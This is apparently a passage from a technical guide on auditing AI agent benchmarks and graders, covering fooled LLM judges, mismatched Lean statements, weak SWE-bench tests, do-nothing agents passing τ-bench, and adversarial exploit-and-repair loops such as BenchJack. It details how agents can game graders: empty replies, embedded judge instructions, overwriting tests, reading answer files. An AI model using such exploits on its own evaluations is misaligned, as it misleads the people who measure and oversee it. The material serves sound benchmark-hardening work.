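An agent graded by a language model can sometimes pass without giving an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that included GPT-4o and models built specifically for grading on five sets of reasoning problems. It gave them ten replies that contained no answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing that reasoning is about to begin. Judges accepted these replies up to 80% of the time, even though they had the reference solution to compare with.

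Newer judges may well be harder to fool, but checking takes little effort. The tester can add empty replies, stock phrases, long lists and confident wrong answers to the validation sample, and confirm that the judge marks them all wrong. An ordinary sample is unlikely to contain many such answers, so a judge can have a high kappa on it and still accept them. Showing the judge only the final answer also helps, because persuasive reasoning then can't influence the verdict.

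### Proof checkers

If the task is to prove a theorem, there may be no short answer to compare. An agent can instead write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If the checker works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions in the file, which is a much stronger guarantee than a judge model can give. But the statement written in Lean may differ from the problem the agent was supposed to solve.

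miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems written in both English and Lean, shows how large this difference can be. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems. Some Lean versions added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. They then had one model translate the English problems into Lean and another prove the results. The best pair scored 77.5% on the test problems when every proof that Lean accepted counted. When proofs of heavily simplified statements earned nothing, the same pair scored 49.2%.

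A judge model does not reliably catch these mistranslations. When one translator had up to 128 attempts at each problem, an automated judge rated about 97% of its statements as correct, while people accepted about 66%. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a bad translation. With a single attempt, the judge was slightly stricter than people, accepting 50% of the statements on the test problems where people accepted 55%.

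Translation can also cause false fails. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. The identity $a - b + b = a$ therefore becomes false when written for natural numbers, and every agent will fail to prove it. Ospanov and colleagues found 16 problems in miniF2F that were unprovable as written.

Extra assumptions can also get a worthless proof accepted. If a statement assumes that $n$ is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and someone has to read the statement to catch this. An agent might also declare the result it needs as a new axiom, or use the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. These are easier to catch because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this check on the 17-million-line proof that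 Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes a procedure that proof graders can copy. The communities started from a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. They also checked that the code compiles and ran several separately written checkers on an exported copy of the proof. In a benchmark, the tester should likewise write the formal statement and let the agent supply only the proof.

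It is easy to forget to check that a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a grader that only checked whether the code compiled would have passed these cases.

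Running several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In the earlier task of counting the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 5 nor 7, an agent might reason that four fifths of numbers are not divisible by 5 and six sevenths are not divisible by 7, multiply 1,000 by both fractions to get 685.7, and round to 686. That answer is correct, so any grader that checks only the final answer will pass it. But the method is an approximation. For the integers below 100, it gives 69, while the correct count is 68.

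Whether this run should count as a success depends on what the score is for. A user who needed this one number got it, but a tester who wants to predict how the agent will do on new problems has learned less than the pass suggests, because the next answer may be wrong. The same applies when an agent guesses which of two magazines came first, or finds the answer online during the test.

Also grading the reasoning would catch some of these cases, but a judge has to read the whole trajectory and will sometimes reject a valid but unusual method. An agent may also do a step correctly without writing it down. For most tests, it is better to base the main score on the final answer and make lucky passes rare. Zhu and colleagues recommend choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess. Testers can also ask each mathematics problem several times with different numbers and give credit only if every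 answer is correct. For example, the rounding method above would pass with a limit of 1,000 but fail with a limit of 100. Testers can then read a sample of the passed runs and report separately how many reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

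## Grading end states in decision tasks and tests in programming tasks

When a task asks an agent to change something, such as putting an object in a cabinet or repairing a program, the grader has to inspect the result. It checks the final state of the environment in decision tasks and runs tests on the changed code in programming tasks. Both methods can reject a good result that the task's designers did not expect, or pass an agent that has achieved nothing.

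### Goal conditions in ALFWorld

ALFWorld turns each household chore into one or more conditions on its list of facts about the room. The spray-bottle chore has only one. If the chore is to put a clean mug in a cabinet, the same mug must be in the cabinet and have the label "clean", which the program adds when the agent washes it in a sink. If a chore requires two bars of soap, the conditions must specify two different objects, because otherwise one bar would satisfy both.

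The program checks the conditions after every action and ends the run as a success as soon as they all hold. The agent therefore never has to detect that it has finished, which makes the test a little easier than the real chore. The check covers only these conditions, so an agent that opened all the drawers and moved the soap along the way would still pass.

### Partial credit in WebShop

WebShop, the simulated store, gives each purchase a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the customer asks for $N_a$ attributes and $N_o$ options, such as a color or size, and sets a price limit. The product has $n_a$ of the attributes, and the agent chose $n_o$ of the options correctly. Let $n_p$ be 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if not. The score is then

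$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{n_a + n_o + n_p}{N_a + N_o + 1}.$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is 1 for the right kind of product and lower for the wrong kind, so an agent that buys a cheap lamp gets little or no reward if the customer wanted a nightstand.

The earlier nightstand example has three requirements: drawers, a nickel finish and a price limit. The right nightstand in the wrong finish scores 2/3, although the customer would probably send it back. Any nightstand within the price limit scores at least 1/3, so a careless agent can earn a fair amount of credit.

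A tester can turn the score into a pass or a fail by setting a cut-off. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a score of at least 0.9 as a success. A purchase of the right type that misses one of $N$ requirements scores $1 - 1/N$, which reaches 0.9 only if $N$ is 10 or more. Few shoppers have ten requirements, so this cut-off is almost the same as requiring a perfect purchase, while a cut-off of 0.6 would pass the nightstand in the wrong finish.

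Averaging the scores without a cut-off can hide a large difference between agents. An agent that scores 0.75 on each of four tasks has the same average as one that completes three tasks and gets nothing for the fourth, but the first agent hasn't completed any. Partial credit is most useful when tasks are so hard that every agent's success rate is near zero, because it can show which agents get further. It should appear alongside the success rate.

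### Comparing databases in τ-bench

Each τ-bench task has a list of reference actions, the tool calls that a correct agent would make. After a run, the grader replays these calls on a fresh copy of the original database to produce the one correct end state, then compares it with the database the agent left behind. The agent fails if the two differ anywhere.

Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but an agent that does nothing at all also passes:

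1. The reference actions don't change the database, because the correct response is to refuse.
2. The grader replays them on a fresh copy, which stays the same.
3. The agent makes no tool calls, so its own database stays the same too.
4. The two databases match, and the task requires no particular text in the reply, so the grader records a success.

This is how the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50). Zhu and colleagues point out that it beat a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%.

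They describe this as an overestimate of 38%, but that is only true of an agent that does nothing. An agent that looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable and refuses to change it deserves to pass, yet it gets the same score as one that does nothing. An agent that did nothing in these 19 tasks and solved half of the other 31 would score 69%.

One remedy is to require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and explained the refusal. Another is to pair each such task with a nearly identical one in which the ticket can be refunded, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. The second is probably better, since it doesn't prescribe how the agent should find out whether a ticket is refundable. At a minimum, testers should report the success rate on these tasks separately.

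### Side effects and alternative end states

Comparing the whole database catches unwanted side effects. If an agent cancels the right order and then a second one by mistake, the final database differs from the expected one and the agent fails. WebArena's graders check only the parts of a site that the task should change, so an agent could pass after damaging something else. Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking parts that should not change.

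Even a full comparison misses harm that doesn't change the database, such as an agent reading out one customer's address to another. To catch this, the grader also has to search the trajectory for forbidden actions.

τ-bench's method accepts only one end state, which is a drawback when several would satisfy the customer. If a customer is happy with either of two flights at the same price and the reference actions book the morning one, an agent that books the evening one fails. Test designers can prevent this by adding details to the customer's instructions until only one result is correct, though real customers are rarely so precise. They can also list every acceptable end state, or write conditions such as "the new flight leaves on Friday, costs no more than the old one, and nothing else has changed". Conditions work best when many results are acceptable, but a missing condition lets bad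 results pass.

The grader must also check for evidence that only a success can produce. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the site's database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, where it can appear even if the database never ran it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

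OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software. Some of its graders found items on live web pages by their labels in the page's code, and when the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser broke. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

### How SWE-bench grades a code change

Each bug report in SWE-bench describes a bug that the project's developers have already fixed with a pull request (a proposed code change). The agent gets the code as it was before the fix and submits a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch, adds the tests from the original pull request and runs two groups of tests. The first group, which OpenAI calls FAIL_TO_PASS, fails on the original code. The second, PASS_TO_PASS, already passes on it. The patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

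An agent that changes nothing fails the tests in the first group, which prevents the problem found in τ-bench. Partial credit would bring the problem back. If the score were the share of tests passed, an empty patch would score 98% on a task with 2 tests in the first group and 98 in the second.

The tests come from a pull request whose author wanted to confirm that one particular fix worked. They can be too weak to catch faulty alternatives, or so specific that they reject correct ones.

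A task from the plotting library seaborn shows the first problem. According to the bug report, a curve-fitting function should handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. One agent's patch removes missing values from each input separately, then raises an error if the inputs differ in length. The patch passes the original test, which has missing values in both inputs. But if only x has a missing value, the lengths differ and the function still fails.

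A hidden test can check for behavior that the bug report doesn't mention, as in one task from the web framework Django. A date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year, and the only change requested in the bug report is to stop the crash. The hidden test passes only if the field returns exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns whatever the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

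### Tests that reject correct patches

The original SWE-bench had many tests of this second kind. In 2024, OpenAI hired software developers to review a sample of 1,699 tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague problem descriptions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026). OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

The review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for features that the description never mentioned. One task describes a single bug, but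 its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full benchmark of 500. If agents could pass only the other 418, no score could exceed 84%. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or 475 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82.

Some of these passes may be good guesses about what the project's developers would do, and others may come from memory. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Django test requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. An over-specific test favors a model that remembers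 the original fix over one that works out a good fix of its own.

Language models can now find many of these tests without a team of engineers reviewing every task. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. It counted a task as over-specific only if both models answered no. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the over-specific ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark.

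Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. With the looser tests, 61% of the patches passed, which raised the scores of the top 30 agents by 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening a test can let bad patches through. When they had the tests loosened the same way for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

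### Tests that accept wrong patches

Researchers look for weak tests by writing stronger ones and running them on patches that have already passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write new tests, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where an agent's patch and the reference patch behaved differently. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had submitted for these tasks, 92 were wrong. The researchers also corrected errors in the program that reads the test results. Across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks, they found 345 wrong patches that had passed.

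*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, found many more. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code near the fix that the existing tests didn't reach. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (about 20%) and affected half of the 500 Verified tasks. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

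But writing stricter tests can create the same problem that OpenAI found. When the researchers checked their new tests by hand, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 20%. Excluding those tasks instead gives 15%. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one task, 25 patches failed because they couldn't handle a numeric database password. The reference patch can, but according to the researchers' summary, the task was only to pass the password to another program in a new way.

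*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that should reduce this problem. A model reads a passing patch and writes tests for requirements that the patch may violate. A test counts against the patch only if it checks something the task requires and the reference patch passes it. A second model reviews each failure. Across five benchmarks, this procedure rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs. The table shows the three largest.

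| Benchmark | Passing runs checked | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 45.7% | 25.8% |

On Verified, it rejected only 7.6% of the passing runs. The agents differ from those in SWE-ABS, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the stricter rule for counting a failure probably explains part of the gap. The overall figure of 34.4% depends mostly on DeepSWE, which accounts for 1,240 of the 1,545 rejections. This is surprising because DeepSWE uses tasks and tests written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests.

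Rajan (2026) also audited DeepSWE, in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, but reached a very different result. Of 1,344 passing patches from five of the benchmark's highest-scoring models, the audit confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. However, 542 of the 1,344 (40%) behaved differently from the reference patch on something the instructions mention, which is close to the 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs that TestJack rejected. The two audits covered different models and versions of the benchmark, but much of their disagreement seems to be about which differences from the reference make a patch wrong.

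Two examples from Yao and colleagues show why this is hard to settle. In one, a program had to produce a smaller compressed file, and the agent cut the end off a valid file, which made it unreadable. The test compared only the file sizes. In the other, the agent added a way to replace selected elements of a list, but the new code failed when someone assigned a list to itself in reverse order. The first patch is useless, while many programmers would accept the second despite its real bug and fix it later. An audit should therefore report how serious the failures are as well as how many it found.

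Random inputs don't guarantee a strong test either. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and the benchmark compares their output with a reference program's output on random inputs, a method called *fuzz testing*. The tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or memory layout, so programs that failed on other shapes or layouts could pass. Zhu and colleagues rechecked a set of these programs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. The inputs also have to affect the output. For example, the relu function turns every negative number into zero, so if all the inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

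### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgment found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the automated review.

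Two groups have since published repaired versions. SWE-Bench Pro Verified started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. Aggarwal and Hu report that 75 of these revisions dealt with tests that were too narrow. SWE-Bench Pro Verified also blocked access to websites where agents could find the original fixes.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks. They repaired 391, discarded 89 and left 251 unchanged apart from general improvements to the grading software. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. In 141 of the repaired or discarded tasks, the main problem was a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions didn't state. For example, one test expected a program to report an app as "Sample", but two agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app".

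They usually repaired such a task by changing its instructions and leaving the tests alone. When they corrected an instruction after an audit, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than asking a reviewer whether the text seems clear, because it shows that a competent programmer can succeed with what the agent will receive.

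In the repaired benchmark, the reference patch passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. Claude Opus 5 completed 99.4% of the 642 tasks, which is strong evidence that many failures on the old version were due to flaws in the tasks rather than errors by the agents.

The repair did less about weak tests. The engineers discarded 33 tasks that had them but wrote almost no new tests. Rajan later asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write wrong patches that would pass, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. An agent trying to solve the task would rarely submit such a patch, so 23% is not an estimate of how many ordinary passes are wrong.

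### Programming benchmarks in late 2026

In August 2026, *Vibe Coding* still described SWE-bench Verified as the standard benchmark for public rankings. It remains useful for comparing an agent with older results, but it can no longer rank the strongest agents because scores are around 95% and so many of its tasks are flawed. The original SWE-Bench Pro has also lost support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had dropped it even before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

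SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a better choice for smaller and cheaper models, which score from about 87% to 97%. It can't reliably rank the leading models, since Dan and colleagues measured 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Even on the 51 hardest tasks, the four best systems scored too close together to distinguish.

Researchers in late 2026 were also using DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks through a computer's command line. When Rajan attacked these benchmarks in the same way, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found wrong solutions that passed for 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1 and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. It found the two in Terminal-Bench only after reading the grader's code. The attacker had one attempt per task in each setting, and would probably find more wrong solutions that pass if it had more attempts.

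Where possible, *Multi-step SWE* uses official test suites, such as the one for the programming language Lua, to avoid depending on the tests from a single pull request. These suites check whether a program follows a published standard, so an agent can write the program in any way that produces the required behavior. This only works for software that has such a standard, which excludes most of the everyday bugs in SWE-bench.

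## Auditing a grader before release

Researchers found most of the flaws described in the last two sections after people had already used the benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark's developers can catch many of these flaws before release. They start with checks that take little effort, comparing the tasks and grader with a list of known problems and then running a few agents that make no real attempt at the tasks. They then have a capable agent attack the grader, repair the grader, and have the agent attack it again.

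### Task validity and outcome validity

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, starts from two conditions. A task has *task validity* if an agent can complete it exactly when it has the ability the developers want to test. A grader has *outcome validity* if it records a pass exactly when the agent has completed the task. Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, writes both conditions as two-way equivalences, which join into a chain:

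$$\text{agent has the ability} \iff \text{agent completes the task} \iff \text{grader records a pass}$$

A task can misrepresent an agent's ability in either direction. An able agent will fail an impossible task, and a less able one can succeed by copying an answer file it can access. The grader can also err in either direction. Weak tests can pass a faulty patch, as in SWE-bench, and a string comparison can reject a correct answer.

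It isn't always clear whether a flaw is a failure of task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues describe τ-bench's do-nothing problem as a failure of task validity, but they score it as a failure of outcome validity and give τ-bench full marks for task validity. A developer needs to fix the problem either way.

The checklist has ten items on tasks, a set of items for each grading method, and thirteen on how developers report results. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Overall scores ranged from 45 out of 100 for KernelBench to 94 for MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions.

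The checklist scores are a poor measure of how serious a flaw is, because every item counts equally. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, scored 80 for task validity even though an agent could overwrite the tests and get 100% without doing any of the jobs. The checklist is more useful as a list of things to fix.

Zhu and colleagues also used it to revise CVE-Bench, a security benchmark that some of them had helped build, and cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Nearly all of that seems to come from the flaw described earlier, in which the grader looked for a pause command without checking that it had run. They found a second flaw because agents kept passing the test for one kind of attack in trial runs. The agents were supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether anything had contacted it, so agents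 could pass by contacting it directly. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%. If agents pass a hard task surprisingly often, or keep failing an easy one, the developers should read the grader's code before they trust the result.

Some flaws are too expensive to remove, and the checklist asks developers to estimate their effect. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, in which agents turn questions into database queries. If a share $e$ of the reference solutions is wrong and the agent's measured accuracy is $p_0$, they estimate its true accuracy as

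$$p = (1-e)\,p_0 + e\,(1-p_0).$$

With $e = 11.65\%$, the top agent's 74.9% becomes about 69%. But the formula assumes that a wrong reference solution reverses every verdict, so that all wrong answers to those questions pass. Most wrong answers would fail anyway, because there are many ways to be wrong. If all of them failed, the true accuracy would be $p_0/(1-e)$, or about 85%. Whether the true accuracy is above or below 74.9% therefore depends on how often agents make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference solutions. A developer would have to check a sample of passes to measure this.

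### Baseline agents

An agent that ends every run immediately should score zero. If it scores more, the grader is counting the starting state or an empty reply as a success. This agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 4.4% of WebArena's tasks.

A second agent should answer at random, or take random legal actions if the task has no answer to submit. Its score shows how much of a real agent's score could come from luck. On questions with four options it will get about 25%, which most testers would expect. They may be more surprised by what happens over repeated runs. The chance that at least one of eight random guesses is right is

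$$1 - 0.75^8 \approx 90\%,$$

so a benchmark that gives credit for one success in eight runs would make this agent look excellent. The developers can ask for answers that are harder to guess, such as a number with several digits. In a simulated house, they can require a more complicated end state that random moves are unlikely to produce.

The third agent lists every answer it can generate, or outputs all the data it can find. It should score no higher than the agent that does nothing. If it scores higher, the grader is probably searching for the reference solution anywhere in the reply. The developers should run this agent again after they fix the grader, since the fix may be partial. In one later audit of WebArena, a single reply containing many common short answers still passed 52 of the 812 tasks after a round of repairs.

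Developers should also check that the reference solution passes every task. If it fails, the task, the environment or the grader is broken. Four of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues reviewed had no automatic way to run this check. Only one, the question-answering benchmark GAIA, reported a score for a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

### Attacking the grader

Baseline agents reveal only simple flaws, because they don't adapt to the grader. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to look for ways to earn a high score without doing the tasks. It works in three stages:

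1. The coding agent reads the benchmark's code and works out where the grader uses anything the tested agent can influence.
2. It searches those places for known kinds of flaw, with help from ordinary programs that scan code for security problems.
3. It writes an exploit (a procedure that earns a pass without completing the task), runs it and improves it until the score stops rising.

The exploit has to go through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent. It can't change the grader before the run starts. Without these rules, anyone who controls the testing machine could produce any score they like, which wouldn't show whether the benchmark is flawed.

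Wang and colleagues tried BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld, and it found working exploits for all of them. On nine, the exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on only 300 of 903 tasks, because the benchmark uses separate graders for different kinds of task and only one grader had the flaw.

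BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total. Wang and colleagues sorted them into eight classes they had drawn up from earlier incidents. They also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for developers. The table describes the classes and the main remedies from the checklist.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent can change the environment in which the grader runs | Copy the agent's work out and grade it where the agent has never had access |
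| Answers within reach | The agent can read or download the reference solutions | Keep them off the agent's machine and block sites that hold them |
| Running the agent's text as code | The grader executes something the agent wrote as an answer | Treat the answer as data and reject anything in the wrong format |
| Manipulating the judge | The answer contains instructions that a judge model follows | Mark off the answer, remove instructions from it and compare verdicts with a rule-based grader |
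| Weak matching | The grader accepts wrong answers that resemble the right one | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers, and test the grader on wrong ones |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader skips a check or treats an error as a pass | Submit an empty answer to every task and count crashes as failures |
| Trusting the agent's reports | The grader relies on logs or test results that the agent could have written | Work out the result again outside the agent's environment |
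| Unnecessary permissions | The agent has administrator rights or internet access it doesn't need | Allow only what the task requires |

The last two checklist questions cover the audit. Reviewers should ask, for everything the grader reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it. They should then attack the whole process, including the setup of each task.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than gaps in the grading logic, but a single one could expose the entire benchmark. Unnecessary permissions rarely broke a benchmark on their own, though they often made another flaw worse. A developer with limited time should start with flaws that affect every task, since even many bugs in individual tasks may barely change the overall score.

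### Repairing it and attacking again

Wang and colleagues gave each exploit to a second coding agent and told it to repair the benchmark. Almost all of the same exploits then failed, but this overstates how well the repairs worked, because BenchJack could usually find new ones. After one round of repairs, new exploits still worked on 400 of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 79 of 88 in SkillsBench and all 17 in FrontierSWE. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro.

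On those four benchmarks, Wang and colleagues continued the loop for three rounds. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They had chosen these benchmarks because the first repairs had worked well, so the loop may not help other benchmarks as much.

According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether repairs to a grader would hold was whether its evidence came from outside the agent's control. In FrontierSWE and SkillsBench, the agent and the grader worked in the same *container*, an isolated environment for running software. The agent could change almost anything there, including the programs the grader relied on, so it could change each new repair too. The developers would have to redesign these benchmarks so that grading happens outside the agent's container.

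Separating the grader from the agent is harder in programming tasks, because the tests have to run the agent's code. SWE-bench Pro's repairs made the working files read-only, cut off the network and moved the program that reads the test results outside the container. This separation removed much of the problem, but after the first round of repairs, exploits still worked on 171 of the 731 tasks (23%), compared with 80% for SWE-bench Verified. All 171 were in Python projects, where the submitted code could still interfere with the reported results because the grader relied on text that the code could produce.

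Separation also can't protect answers that are already public. The repair to MLE-bench moved the private answers out of the agent's environment, but the exploit still worked on 74 of 75 competitions because an agent could recover the answers from public competition data. The developers would need new data, or at least data that an agent can't match with the public version.

A similar loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) separates the agent from the grader before the first attack. The attacker can read the grader's code but not edit it. A judge model then checks each attempt that passes, so that nobody changes the grader to block an honest solution. Rajan reports that this loop lowered Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. The loop can also end because its budget runs out, so developers should report why it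 stopped.

### Checking that good solutions still pass

A grader that fails every answer can't be exploited, so an audit also needs to check that honest solutions pass. Wang and colleagues measured how many tasks remained exploitable, but their loop had no agent to confirm that honest solutions still passed. Some of their repairs seem to have made the graders more likely to fail honest solutions.

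In one MLE-bench competition, the score needed for a gold medal was already the highest possible. The repair required agents to beat that score instead of matching it, so even perfect predictions could earn only silver. Wang and colleagues list this among the repairs that worked, because it stopped the exploit from winning gold. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, which the agent is supposed to recognize as impossible. After the repair, the agent got credit for this only if it had taken at least three other actions first, so an agent that spotted the problem immediately would fail. Another OSWorld repair gave every agent zero on tasks where the grader had read the expected result from the agent's own machine. This closes the loophole, but those tasks can no longer distinguish between agents.

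*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) adds a third agent to guard against repairs that make a grader too strict. One agent attacks the grader, a second repairs it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. If the third agent can no longer pass, the repair may be too strict. For KernelBench, the loop replaces the third agent with the reference solution, which is cheaper and more predictable but shows only that one approach still works. For example, one BIRD task is to find details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. A grader can accept the first and reject the second, so developers should also test at least one good solution that differs from the reference.

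Auditors should run these checks rather than ask a model whether a repair looks right. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) rejected the reference patch. In an experiment that did not check the new tests against the reference patch, a judge model classified 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

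These numbers come from a small sample and an older model, so they probably overstate how often a current model would write a bad test. The check keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Rajan later used this check on the data behind an open coding agent and obtained tests that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

### What an audit can miss

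In their 2025 review, Zhu and colleagues recorded no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld. In 2026, BenchJack got near-perfect scores on all three. Zhu and colleagues had correctly concluded that SWE-bench's agents couldn't reach the reference solutions, but their checklist had no item on whether a submitted patch could change the reported test results. BenchJack's eight classes also come from past incidents, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete for new kinds of benchmark.

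The result also depends on the attacking model. Rajan gave two models the same instructions to attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8% over three attempts. An audit should therefore name the attacking model, and developers should repeat the audit when a much stronger model appears.

Some of those exploits may have been acceptable solutions. Rajan counted a patch as an exploit if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. When only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report counted, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. The stronger model still found more than twice as many, but the definition affects the rates about as much as the choice of attacker does. An attacker may also solve the task by accident. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of the reference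 patch, 31% of its apparently successful exploits were correct fixes.

A successful attack also shows only that an exploit is possible, and developers have to read actual runs to learn how often agents use one. A grader that withstands attack may still accept ordinary mistakes. To check for this, Rajan damaged the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values. Five of the graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong, although Rajan's attacking agents hadn't managed to exploit any of those five tasks. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations the task required were missing.

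## Checking that the evaluation software measured what it reports

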